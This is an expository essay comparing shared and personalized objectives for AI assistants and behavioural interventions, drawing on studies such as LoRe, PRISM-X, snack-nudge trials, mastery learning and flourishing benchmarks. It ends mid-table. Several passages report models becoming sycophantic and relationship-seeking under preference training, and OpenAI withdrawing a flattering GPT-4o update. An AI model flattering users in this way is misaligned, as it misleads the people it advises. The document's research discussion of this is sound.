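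The null result therefore gives some support for a company's use of one standard for the quality of its writing. It is much weaker evidence for using one standard for the quality of users' lives, because few of the choices may have depended on users' quality of life.

### The error behind LoRe's published accuracies

Bose and colleagues reported much higher accuracies for LoRe than Eldagla and colleagues could reproduce. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to an error in LoRe's released code. The code stored each preferred reply as ordinary text but each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected reply reached the model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could identify the preferred reply by its punctuation without learning anything about the person who chose it.

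The held-back choices had the same flaw, so the usual check for overfitting didn't catch it. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, roughly what the existing reward model achieved without personalization. They say LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected the published numbers.

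They corrected a second mistake. The code was supposed to keep LoRe's dimensions close to the existing reward model's scoring rule, but it had loaded an unrelated part of the model instead.

With both corrections, LoRe did about 3 percentage points worse on Community Alignment than the existing reward model. It predicted 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on but only 61 percent of the held-back ones, so it had largely memorized its training data. Eldagla and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they ran LoRe's own code and gave both methods the same data.

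The error removes what had looked like strong evidence that LoRe's formula captures differences between real people, though it doesn't affect the formula itself or the theorems about shared dimensions. Anyone who reuses the original preprocessing would get inflated results too, so reported gains on these datasets are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers prepared the replies.

### Other comparisons of shared and personal objectives

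Kang describes the evidence for personalized methods as mixed. As a negative example, Kang cites *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025), by Rezk, Pan and colleagues, who found that methods without personalization often match or beat personalized ones, both in predicting people's choices and in the quality of the replies a system then produced. The second comparison matters because a reward model can improve its predictions slightly without changing what the system tells anyone.

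*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing choices that depend on what a particular person wants. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that user wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote two replies to each question, one that covered those points and one that deliberately avoided them. Human reviewers gave both sets of replies high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. For covering the user's points, the first set averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second less than 1.5.

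The best general model picked the right reply in at most 75.9 percent of cases in any of the three subject areas. Five methods designed for personalization scored between 48.8 and 67.6 percent. These scores are weak evidence against personal objectives because each user supplied only one question, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several.

In the main comparison, the general models received no information about the user, yet the best one still chose correctly about three times in four. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individuals want and what people generally want. That model had also written the replies, and reviewers had rated the rejected replies slightly lower for helpfulness, so its accuracy may partly reflect those advantages. A system that knew what the user wanted could in principle get the remaining quarter right.

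Some studies do find gains:

- *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports accuracies of 93.8 and 94.6 percent on two test sets for a personalized reward model. A general reward model of similar size scored 67.8 and 69.2 percent.
- *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that separate reward models for groups of workers fitted each group better. It describes the work as preliminary, and its objectives belong to groups, so a worker who differs from the rest of her group would still be scored by their standard.
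- Cai and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms the alternatives they tried.

These findings don't directly contradict Eldagla and colleagues' result, because the tests differ in what people were choosing between and in what the personalized model was compared with. A personalized model can easily beat an off-the-shelf reward model just because it was trained on more relevant data. Eldagla and colleagues' model beat one by 0.030 even with its personal terms set to zero. A shared objective trained on data from the same people is a fairer comparison.

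### Returning to the same people

PRISM-X makes that comparison with real users. Two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which:

- a generic model
- a model trained on everybody's PRISM preferences pooled together
- a model trained on the same preferences but with a personal component for each participant
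- a generic model that received a written description of the participant

The personal component has the same structure as LoRe's, with personal weights on shared building blocks.

Participants first compared one reply from each model, then talked to all four and rated the conversations from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a personal component | 31.8% | +5.8 |
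| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Generic with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The pooled model achieved about three quarters of the personal model's advantage in ratings without any personalization. The remaining difference, 1.46 points out of 100, was statistically significant. The difference in first choices was borderline significant, and the difference in which model people ranked first after the full conversations was not significant. Participants said they would pay 10 cents more for a weekly subscription to the personal model than to the pooled one.

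The description of the user made people like the model less, mostly because it gave shorter replies. In general, each additional 100 characters in a reply multiplied the odds of a participant choosing it by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost more of its advantage over the generic model than the personal model did. They take this as a sign that fitting a model to an individual brings some benefit beyond longer text.

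A small average could also hide a large benefit for a few people. If 5 percent of participants had standards as unusual as Ana's and rated the personal model 29 points higher, while nobody else noticed a difference, the average gain would be about 1.5 points. The published averages are consistent with either this or a slight benefit for everyone, and whether a shared objective harms a minority depends on which is true.

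People's inconsistency limits how much any of these experiments can find. Participants gave their highest rating and their first-place ranking to the same model in only 68.8 percent of trials, although both judgments were about the same conversations. Some of the apparent personal taste in a single choice would disappear if the person chose again.

### What personal and pooled ratings have in common

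PRISM-X also found a problem in both the personal and the pooled model. Compared with the models that had no training on PRISM preferences, they were more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and they tried harder to form a relationship with the user. Another language model scored both traits on scales from 1 to 10. Sycophancy rose by 0.50 and relationship-seeking by 0.63.

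Participants rewarded this behaviour. Kirk and colleagues found that an extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, even after adjusting for length and the other traits. An extra point of specificity, meaning concrete advice instead of platitudes, went with a rating 4.88 points higher, so people also rewarded useful qualities.

The personal model used each participant's own ratings, but it took ratings as the measure of a good reply for everyone. Of the five levels of personalization, it varied the weights but not the underlying standard. If Wen rates replies highly when they praise her thesis, an objective fitted to her alone could flatter her more precisely than the pooled one would. Personalizing the objective doesn't protect her from this, because the problem is what her ratings measure.

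Kirk and colleagues didn't follow participants for long enough to learn whether this harmed them. One of the four conversations was about emotional well-being, which the original PRISM tasks hadn't covered, and people preferred the trained models there too. But participants judged the models after talking to them for a few minutes, so the experiment tests whether a personal objective fits someone's immediate preferences between conversations better than a shared one does. It leaves open whether following the advice makes anyone's life go better, under any theory of well-being.

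### Simulated users

Kirk and colleagues note that researchers usually evaluate personalized methods on language models that simulate users. To check whether this works, they gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and written statements and asked it to take that person's place.

The simulated users reproduced the broad ranking of the four models very well but were much worse at matching individual participants' preferences. When the simulator read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite model 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. When it held its own conversations, its accuracy was 32.3 percent.

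The version of the simulator that was given the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, whereas real people had slightly favored the personal one. Simulated users are thus least reliable when comparing pooled and personal models, the comparison that matters most here. A developer who relied on them could wrongly conclude that personal objectives are worthwhile, or that they aren't.

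### Choosing how to be persuaded

Behavioural trials usually personalize tactics rather than objectives. For example, a phone program might learn the best moment to suggest a walk to each user, but judge the result by everyone's step counts. A trial of such a program can show that people walk more, but not whether someone who walked less and spent the time painting had a worse month.

Lipman, Sukurica and colleagues, in *Tailoring through choice*, went a step further by letting people choose the tactic themselves. They approached 839 students at Dutch universities and offered each of them a healthier or a less healthy snack, such as a mandarin or a small candy bar. There were three ways of encouraging the healthier choice:

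- a payment of 10 cents, taped to the fruit
- a note of the calories in both snacks
- a message that more than 60 percent of people in a similar experiment had chosen the healthy option

The researchers first assigned students at random to one of two arms. In one arm, 399 students chose which of three encouragements they would receive. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned students one of the three or none. This design separates the effect of an encouragement from the effect of having chosen it. Without random assignment, students who chose calorie labels might have eaten more fruit only because people who read labels tend to eat more fruit anyway.

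Among the students who could choose a tactic, 51 percent took the money, 41 percent took the calorie information, and 8 percent took the message about other people. With no encouragement, 59.4 percent of students picked the healthier snack, compared with 66.6 percent of those assigned a tactic and 69.7 percent of those who chose one.

The figures rise in the order expected if tailoring works, but the evidence is weak. According to the abstract, self-chosen tactics significantly increased healthy choices compared with no encouragement, but the simple comparison gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference became significant only when Lipman and colleagues adjusted for students' characteristics. The figure was only 3.1 percentage points higher for students who chose a tactic than for those who were assigned one. With groups of this size, the margin of error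 on that difference is about 7 points in either direction, so choosing could have helped noticeably or done slight harm.

An earlier pilot with 127 people had much more promising results. Eleven of the 64 people who chose their own tactic switched from the unhealthy snack to the healthy one, compared with one of the 63 who were assigned a tactic. The larger trial, which compared students with a proper control group, found no effect of that size. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was probably too small to detect the effects that remained. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis that found that people who choose their own health intervention are less likely to drop out and more likely to stick to it, though the effect of choosing on their behaviour remains unclear.

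### An end the students couldn't choose

The trial let students choose the tactic but not the aim. The researchers asked students which intervention would best get them to pick the healthier option. They left out the option of no encouragement because they didn't want students to opt out. A student who had skipped breakfast and wanted the candy bar could choose how the researchers would try to change her mind, but they counted her as a failure if she ate it anyway.

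This is a reasonable way to test whether choosing a tactic helps people eat fruit, but it doesn't test whether eating fruit was what each student wanted or what was good for them that day. Students who rated the healthy snack as tastier were much more likely to have chosen it, although they gave those ratings afterwards and may have been justifying their choice.

An invented example shows how much the common outcome can hide. Suppose that in the morning, 70 of 100 students say they want fruit later and 30 say they want a treat. Without encouragement, 50 of the first group and 9 of the second take fruit. A tailored intervention raises the total from 59 to 70.

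| | Take the fruit | Eat what they had said they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 59 | 71 |
| Encouragement works on those who wanted fruit | 70 | 82 |
| Encouragement works on those who wanted a treat | 70 | 60 |

In both cases, 11 more students take the fruit, and the trial's reported success is the same. In the first case, the intervention helps students resist a temptation they wanted to resist, while in the second it talks them out of what they had planned. A defender of a common end could reply that the fruit was better for all of them, whatever they had said, and the trial has no data that could settle this.

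Such data would be easy to collect. Researchers could ask students what they wanted before mentioning the interventions, include no encouragement as an option, and report both sets of results. The mock-supermarket trial of personalized nudges went partway because it measured shoppers' satisfaction with their food choices, but satisfaction is also a single scale applied to everyone.

### Experiments that could test the end itself

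Testing whether an objective fits a person requires varying the objective. A company could borrow a comparison from Eldagla and colleagues, giving some users an assistant trained on their own objective and others one trained on a stranger's, without telling them which they had. If both groups did equally well, the personal objectives would have captured nothing important about the users. This control would also show whether people simply like anything labeled personalized.

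A larger trial could vary tactics and ends separately. It would assign people at random to one of four versions of the wellness assistant:

| | Standard tactics | Tailored tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction for everyone | Version A | Version B |
| An aim each user chooses | Version C | Version D |

Comparing A with B would show how much tailored tactics help when the end is fixed, which is what most behavioural trials measure. Comparing B with D would show what people gain or lose when they can also choose the end. If only the tactics need to be personal, users of B should do about as well as users of D, even when judged by the aims they would have chosen for themselves. To check this, the researchers would have to ask everyone for an aim at the start, including people whose assistant would not use it.

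Recording aims early also limits a problem in any long trial of advice, which is that a year with the assistant could change what people want until it matches what they got. An additional group with no assistant would show how much aims drift anyway. PRISM-X suggests that people can be consistent over such a period. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Life plans may be less stable than opinions about AI, particularly for someone in Tomas's position.

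Participants in PRISM-X would probably also rather state their aims than have a system guess them. They rated the acceptability of personalization based on people's explicit judgements at 74.2 out of 100, and of personalization based on preferences inferred from things like chat histories or psychological characteristics at 52.5. A trial could also compare stated and inferred aims by having the system pursue the stated aim for some users and the inferred aim for others.

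The hardest part of the design is deciding which version did best. Scoring all four by life satisfaction would favour A and B, which were trained on it, and scoring them by the chosen aims would favour C and D. Ana's two scores had the same problem. Researchers could reduce this bias by announcing several measures in advance, including some that no version was trained on, such as how people spend their time or what their close friends report. They could also let participants try two versions and see which one they keep.

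If one version came out ahead on every measure, people who hold different theories of well-being could agree that it was better. If B won on satisfaction and D won on the aims that people had chosen, the trial would have measured how much difference a shared end made on each. Its results couldn't determine which measure to use, because that depends on which of the disputed theories of well-being is right.

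## What schools and AI developers fix before they personalize

For more than half a century, schools have compared standard and tailored teaching, nearly always judging both by the same tests, so they have a long record of what happens when teachers vary the means but keep the same end. AI developers now face similar choices about adults, and some researchers want them to aim directly at well-being.

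### Mastery learning

In 1963 the psychologist John Carroll proposed that how much a pupil learns depends on the time she spends relative to the time she needs:

degree of learning = f(time spent / time needed).

Suppose a class spends six hours on fractions. Leila needs four hours to master the unit, and Sam needs ten. If learning is proportional to time spent divided by time needed, Leila masters the unit with time to spare and Sam learns 60 percent of it. An ordinary timetable fixes the time pupils spend on a unit and lets the amount they learn vary.

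Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist, proposed the reverse in 1968. In mastery learning, a teacher divides a course into short units and sets a pass mark for each unit's test, often 80 or 90 percent. Pupils who pass do extra work. The others get new explanations and more practice, then take a second version of the test. Sam gets his ten hours, but he must reach the same level as Leila.

*Effectiveness of Mastery Learning Programs* (Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns, 1990) pooled 108 evaluations and found an average gain of about half a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to roughly the 70th. Robert Slavin's earlier review, *Mastery Learning Reconsidered* (1987), found moderate gains on tests that experimenters had written to match the lessons but almost none on standardized tests. Mastery learning may therefore be better at getting pupils to the target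 it sets than at improving their learning in general.

Once Sam reaches the pass mark, nothing in the scheme pushes him to do more fractions, whereas the wellness company trains its assistant to raise the satisfaction score as far as possible. But even a minimum can take a slow pupil a lot of time. Over ten units like this one, Sam spends 60 more hours than Leila reaching the common level, and he might have preferred to spend those hours drawing.

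### Whose goals the software serves

Software companies promised to do what Bloom's teachers did, but continuously and for every pupil. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, examined that promise in 2014 on her blog Hack Education. One of her examples, Knewton, had raised over $105 million and claimed to collect more than a million data points per student each semester. Knewton listed the concepts in a textbook, analysed each student's clicks, and recommended what to click on next to get the student through the material as quickly and successfully as possible.

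Watters argued that Knewton tailored each student's path while the content, goals and metrics stayed standardized, and that the goals usually belonged to the educator or administrator. She contrasted this "personalized" learning with the "personal" learning that progressive educators had wanted, in which students follow their own curiosity. She also doubted some of the tailoring, because Knewton's executives appealed to "learning styles", a popular idea with no scientific support. She worried more that the software might work and, as a result, leave pupils with less agency and less practice at debating and solving problems together.

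Gideon Dishon's *New data, old tensions* (2017) traces the problem to a disagreement within progressive education. Dishon reads personalized learning as a version of what Rousseau called well-regulated freedom, in which a pupil's freedom is a means of making his learning more effective. In Rousseau's *Emile*, for example, the boy chooses to plant beans, and his tutor lets him use a plot where the gardener has already sown melons. The gardener digs the beans up, and Emile learns about property, as the tutor had planned. Dishon argues that handing such decisions to algorithms makes this kind of regulation easier to carry out and easier to justify.

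John Dewey objected that Rousseau's model was individualized and aimed at an end fixed beforehand. Dishon uses that objection to suggest that data could instead support social interaction and the education of democratic citizens. On this view, giving Emile his own goals wouldn't be enough, because if he worked towards them alone, he would still miss the experience of forming goals with other people.

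The wellness assistant acts like Rousseau's tutor when it waits until spring to suggest the walking group to Tomas. He will feel that he decided for himself, and in a sense he will have. But unlike Rousseau's pupil, he is an adult, and he did not ask for a tutor.

### RAND's evaluations

*Continued Progress* (2015), a RAND Corporation study by John Pane and colleagues, tested whether personalized schooling raises attainment. It compared about 11,000 pupils in 62 American schools that had adopted various personalized practices with a "virtual comparison group" of similar pupils elsewhere with similar starting scores. Over two years, the pupils in the personalized schools gained 0.27 standard deviations more in mathematics and 0.19 more in reading. A pupil who would otherwise have been at the 50th percentile in mathematics would end up at about the 61st.

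A second evaluation, *Informing Progress* (2017), covered about 40 schools over one year and found smaller effects, roughly 0.09 in mathematics and 0.07 in reading, or about 3 percentile points in each. Only the mathematics result was statistically significant.

RAND did not assign schools or pupils at random. The schools had sought grants to redesign themselves, so some of the gain could come from ambitious staff or from other changes made at the same time. The evidence suggests that tailored teaching can help pupils modestly, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

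Both evaluations measured attainment with an adaptive test, which gives harder questions to children who answer correctly and easier ones to those who don't, then places every child on the same scale. This personalizes the means while keeping a common standard. The scores can't show whether personalized schools helped pupils pursue their own interests, because if a pupil spent the year learning to build guitars, the test would measure only her mathematics and reading.

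The 2017 report also described how teachers wanted pupils to progress at their own pace but were under pressure to cover the content set for each grade. These grade standards often limited how much the pace could vary.

### The case for common standards

Defenders of common standards can argue that Sam could have been harmed if the school had personalized his ends too. At nine he is bad at fractions and loves drawing. Software that inferred his goals from his record, or from the records of children in his neighbourhood, might give him less mathematics, and he would probably be happy about it. At seventeen he decides to become an architect and finds that he can't because he hasn't learned enough mathematics. A common standard would have protected him from other people's low expectations and from his own preferences at nine.

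This was part of the reasoning behind No Child Left Behind, the American law of 2001 that required each state to test its pupils against one set of state standards. Schools had to report results separately for poor pupils, disabled pupils and racial groups, so that a good average couldn't hide the neglect of one group. No one could have compared these groups if each pupil had been tested against a private standard. Watters is also concerned about inequality, but she asks which children will get algorithms and which will get an education centred on the child. Her example is Rocketship, a chain of charter schools that advertised its adaptive software.

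The defence is persuasive for reading and arithmetic, partly because they are useful for almost any plan a child might later form. Holding Sam to a common standard at nine leaves him more ends to choose from at seventeen. A theory of well-being is different, because a company that decides a good life is a satisfied one has also decided what Wen's other achievements are for. Schools also have an accepted authority over children that a wellness company doesn't have over adults.

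But low expectations can harm adults too. If Tomas has concluded that nobody will want his company again, an assistant that adopted his standard would help him settle for very little. A common minimum, such as having someone to call when he is ill, would give the assistant a reason to keep raising the subject. The record of schools is therefore stronger evidence for shared minimums than for a single score for an assistant to maximize.

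### Flourishing as a governing objective

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose something more ambitious than a minimum. They argue that companies judge AI by narrow measures such as engagement and profit, and that human flourishing should become "a governing objective function" for it. By flourishing they mean how far all aspects of a person's life are good, including the conditions around her. They write the change as

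R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are their weights. As AI makes goods more abundant, they expect β to approach 1.

F is a weighted sum of six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. The weights add up to 1 and are the same for everyone; Ruan and colleagues describe them as "societal weighting preferences". Another version of the formula has weights that differ between people, but these determine how much each person's flourishing counts in the total, for instance to favour the worst off, and don't change what that flourishing consists of.

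Wen's thesis could count toward her flourishing as part of spiritual well-being, which includes meaning and purpose. Suppose another year on it would raise her spiritual well-being by 3 points, lower her emotional well-being by 3 and her relational well-being by 2, and leave the other dimensions unchanged. With equal weights, her flourishing falls by a third of a point. If spiritual well-being has a weight of 0.5 and the other dimensions 0.1 each, her flourishing rises by 1 point. Whether the system should encourage her therefore depends on the weights.

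Ruan and colleagues want these set through public participation, ethical and regulatory requirements, and deliberation suited to the context, not by the deploying organization alone. This would improve on the wellness assistant by taking the choice of standard away from the company. A town or workplace could also set different weights from its neighbours. But Wen would have one voice among many in deciding what counts as her own good, and if the majority cared mostly about cheerfulness, the system would advise her accordingly.

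The framework's best feature is a set of safeguards against trading one dimension for another. An organization should normally expand an AI system only if the system meets five conditions:

1. It increases total flourishing, compared with what would have happened without it.
2. It leaves no important dimension below an agreed threshold.
3. It causes no unacceptable loss to any group it substantially affects.
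4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about cause.
5. It does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

Ruan and colleagues illustrate these safeguards with an imagined firm that brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. This would count as a success in an ordinary appraisal, but the safeguards would require the firm to redesign the work, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains. Here a shared standard with several dimensions protects workers because it includes their losses as well as the firm's gains.

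The thresholds could fit unusual lives poorly. The framework defines financial well-being partly as the ability to withstand shocks and make meaningful economic choices, and a monk gives up both when he takes a vow of poverty. An assistant that helped young men enter monasteries might fail the second condition even though it did what they wanted. Letting people waive the threshold for themselves would avoid this, but employers might then press workers to waive it.

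The safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the formula for R. In a simple sum, a large enough rise in profit can make up for any loss of flourishing. If α and β are both 0.5, a gain of 4 in profit outweighs a loss of 3 in flourishing, on whatever common scale the designers have used. Ruan and colleagues recognize the danger of unrestricted aggregation. They say that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they propose it "not as a ready-made universal reward function" but as an aid to decisions. That proposal is much easier to defend, but they still conclude that designers should build flourishing directly into objective functions.

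### Guidance that the user authorizes

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want AI to support flourishing, but in a "user-authored" way that gives the individual a larger role. The group, which includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, complains that work on AI safety covers what systems must avoid but not what they should be good for.

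They care most about who decides on the goal. In consented guidance, a user authorizes a system to help her act in line with her own higher-order goals. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines or enforces the goals on her behalf. Suppose Wen tells her assistant in January to talk her out of quitting her thesis whenever she has had a bad night, and in March it reminds her why she started. If the company had programmed that reminder because it values achievement, the company would be imposing its own goal, even if the wording were identical.

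The distinction addresses the fifth level of personalization, who chooses the theory of well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose among hedonic, desire, objective-list and perfectionist theories. Perfectionism holds that a good life exercises characteristic human capacities well. They suggest that the four work together, since virtues help people achieve goals, which bring satisfaction and then happiness. This is often true, but it doesn't address cases where the theories conflict. The monk and the runner each had to choose between lives that the theories ranked differently, and an assistant can't help either of them pursue both lives at once.

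Consent can be ambiguous too. Suppose Wen tells the assistant in June that she really has changed her mind and wants to leave. She might be having the kind of night she warned it about, or she might have thought carefully for five months. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, its guidance fails when she wanted it most, but if it follows the January instruction, she loses some control over her own life. A one-week waiting period might be a sensible compromise, provided she had agreed to it. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist a user's stated wishes and who has the standing to define flourishing.

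The technical proposals from Laukkonen and colleagues bring back some shared ends. They want developers to add more writing that exemplifies flourishing to the data on which models first train, and they cite evidence that this early training drives much of a model's later behaviour. By the time Wen states her goals, the system will already have learned from that writing what growth and good judgement look like. Laukkonen and colleagues see the risk and want a variety of base models that communities can adapt to their own values, with oversight spread across many institutions.

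Measurement can also bring back a common standard. To get quick evidence on whether a system helps people, some researchers who leave the goal to the user suggest tracking users' sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness, which come from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. Psychologists who use the theory would say that a monk under a vow of obedience can still be autonomous, because autonomy means endorsing what one does and he endorses his vow. That answer works for the monk, but it shows that researchers who let users choose the goal may still choose the scale on which they judge the result.

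Ruan and colleagues describe their framework as an extension of this agenda. The two differ most when an individual disagrees with her society. *Optimising for Flourishing* would then apply the weights the public had chosen, while *Positive Alignment* would let her direct her own assistant, within limits it leaves others to work out.

### How the Flourishing AI Benchmark makes a score

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) already turns a theory of this kind into a score. Its Flourishing AI Benchmark consists of 1,229 questions for a model about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The researchers, who work for the technology company Gloo and the consultancy Valkyrie Intelligence, took most of the questions from existing tests. The first six topics come from a framework by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard,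 whose Global Flourishing Study surveys people in 22 countries.

The score for each topic has three parts:

- **Objective:** the percentage of questions with a set answer that the model gets right.
- **Subjective:** how well its advice on the topic supports flourishing, from 0 to 100.
- **Tangential:** how well its answers to questions on other topics handle this one, where they touch on it.

Other language models judge the advice while playing the role of experts such as financial professionals. They answer 25 yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether a person could act on it. The weighted answers add up to a total between −103 and 32.5. The benchmark sets any negative total to 0 and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 100, so a total of 13 becomes 40.

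A geometric mean then combines the scores for the three parts. It is the cube root of their product, and a low score lowers it more than it lowers an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models, scored 74, 43 and 25 on the three parts of faith. The ordinary average of those scores is 47, but their geometric mean is 43. o3's overall score, a second geometric mean across the seven topics, was 72. None of the models reached 90, the threshold Hilliard and colleagues chose for strong alignment, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

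The list of topics greatly affects the result. VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, but not as a principal component of it. Gloo and its collaborators added faith as a separate topic, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Without the faith score, o3's overall score would be 78, based on the other six topics. Including faith would give a developer that trained a model to raise its benchmark score a strong incentive to improve the model's answers about faith. Many secular users would dispute the decision to count faith as part of flourishing, and the monk could equally dispute a decision to leave it out.

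The benchmark scores one reply to one message, with no information about who sent it. In one sample question, a user asks how to tell whether they are isolating themselves too much. A widower in mourning and a student avoiding her flatmates would need different answers. The benchmark also gives the minimum score to a reply that is useless because it defers or doesn't answer. This discourages evasion, but a judge might treat "that depends on what you want" as evasive even when it is the right way to begin.

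More than a fifth of the questions also tie the theory to a time and place by asking which of two actions is clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards as of 2020. GPT-4o mini, which was one of the judges, got 6 percent of these right, far below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the questions may measure something besides moral knowledge.

Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may favour Western ideas, and that researchers would need to follow people over time to find out whether they flourish after taking a model's advice. Like Ruan and colleagues, they prevent success on one dimension from hiding failure on another. But the benchmark currently measures whether advice looks right according to a chosen theory, and can't be used to tell whether that theory suits the person being advised.

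### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promise

The companies that make the most widely used AI assistants don't claim to maximize flourishing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the company's intentions for its models, separates root-level rules from defaults, some of which users and developers can change. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users "make their own best decisions", avoid steering them with an agenda, and work to understand their goals.

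But some ends are fixed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a rule in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", that the assistant should avoid behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on it. This is a root-level rule, so nobody can override it in a conversation. If Tomas wanted to spend his year of mourning talking only to ChatGPT, he could not authorize it to encourage him. OpenAI also added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and revised them in August 2026. For those users, the assistant should encourage the involvement of parents and other trusted adults when there are credible risks.

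The rule about real-world ties is more like a minimum requirement than a score to maximize. It protects one good for everyone and leaves Tomas free to decide how much company he wants beyond that. It may be wrong for a few people, such as hermits, but it constrains them much less than an instruction to maximize their social contact would.

Anthropic gives its assistant, Claude, more discretion. Laukkonen and colleagues describe the constitution Anthropic issued in January 2026 as about eighty pages long and based more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. Anthropic wants Claude to help people on their own terms while giving weight to their long-term flourishing, and it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This is close to a desire theory that ranks considered wishes above passing ones. Its instruction that Claude draw on accumulated human wisdom about being a good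 presence in someone's life works more like a short objective list, since flattery and isolation count as harmful, and honesty and connection as signs of care.

Meta's clearest statement of its aims is *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), a short document in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised an AI that helps each person achieve her own goals and become who she aspires to be, and that people direct towards what they value. Taken literally, this personalizes all five levels. But the document gives much less detail than the other two companies' documents about what the assistant should do when a user's goals are bad for her. Meta also announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize advertising, an objective that its users did not choose.

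| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Users can set tone, warmth and use of emoji | Adapts to the person | Adapts to the person |
| Action | Follows the user's goals within fixed rules | Helps people on their own terms | Helps with the user's goals |
| Weights on goods | Mostly the user's, with ties to other people protected | Mostly the user's, with long-term flourishing always counting | The user's |
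| Theory of well-being | None stated, but some goods fixed for everyone | Largely what a person would endorse on reflection | Whatever each person values |
| Who chooses the theory | OpenAI sets the limits and users choose within them | Anthropic sets the approach and users supply the content | The user, by Meta's account |

All three companies therefore leave more to the user than the wellness company does. But their documents record intentions, and a model learns from the scores it gets in training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, even though the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model fitted its flattery to each user's conversation, but the training objective was shared, so the mistake in it affected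 all users at once.

### How alike different models are

Even if companies say that users set the ends, their assistants can give similar answers to questions with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies from each model to each request, using settings that allow some randomness. Most of the replies to a request for a metaphor about time described it as a river, and most of the others described it as a weaver.

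To compare replies, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how close the lists were. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 71 to 82 percent. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise report that leading models are much more alike than human populations are.

Similar answers are weak evidence of a common end. Models from different companies train on much of the same text, and some train on one another's output, so they could favour river metaphors without sharing a standard for good metaphors. People with different ends can also give the same advice, such as telling Amara to sleep after a double shift.

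A system can vary its answers while pursuing a single end, as the wellness assistant does when it tailors all its messages to raise one score. A better test would keep the situation fixed and change only what the person says she cares about. Researchers could ask several assistants whether Wen should cut her hours, first without telling them anything more and then after she explains that the thesis matters more to her than a pleasant year. If they all advised her to cut her hours both times, that would suggest they share a standard that her own view doesn't affect. If their advice changed, their first answers may have been alike only because they knew so little about her.

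Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of many replies, and found that reward models matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed. As a training objective, such a reward model would be least reliable on the questions where users' standards differ.

Whatever its cause, the similarity of models also matters because the main protection for users of the wellness assistant is that they can leave. Leaving protects Wen much less if she then asks four competitors what to do with her year and gets nearly the same answer from each.

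## Surveys and measures of how far people's ends differ

If almost everyone wanted the same goods in the same proportions, it would matter much less that competing assistants give similar advice. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets are weak evidence about whether they do, because they record which replies people prefer. Other researchers have asked people directly how much of each good they have or how much of one they would give up for another.

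### The Global Flourishing Study

In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report the first wave of a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries, using nationally representative samples. They plan to survey the same people every year for five years. Their index covers the six domains that the Flourishing AI Benchmark borrowed: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People answer two questions per domain on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, one character question has them rate how true it is that they can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. A person's score is the unweighted average of all twelve answers.

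Indonesia had the highest average, 8.10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89. Most of the other countries were close together, and people within a country differed much more than the country averages did. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about 0.5 for the 22 country averages and between 1.3 and 2.0 for people within a country.

Countries also differ in which goods their people have. VanderWeele and colleagues calculated the index with and without financial security, and this table shows the approximate financial security scores implied by the two versions.

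| | The other five domains | Financial security | All six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7.63 | 4.0 | 7.02 |
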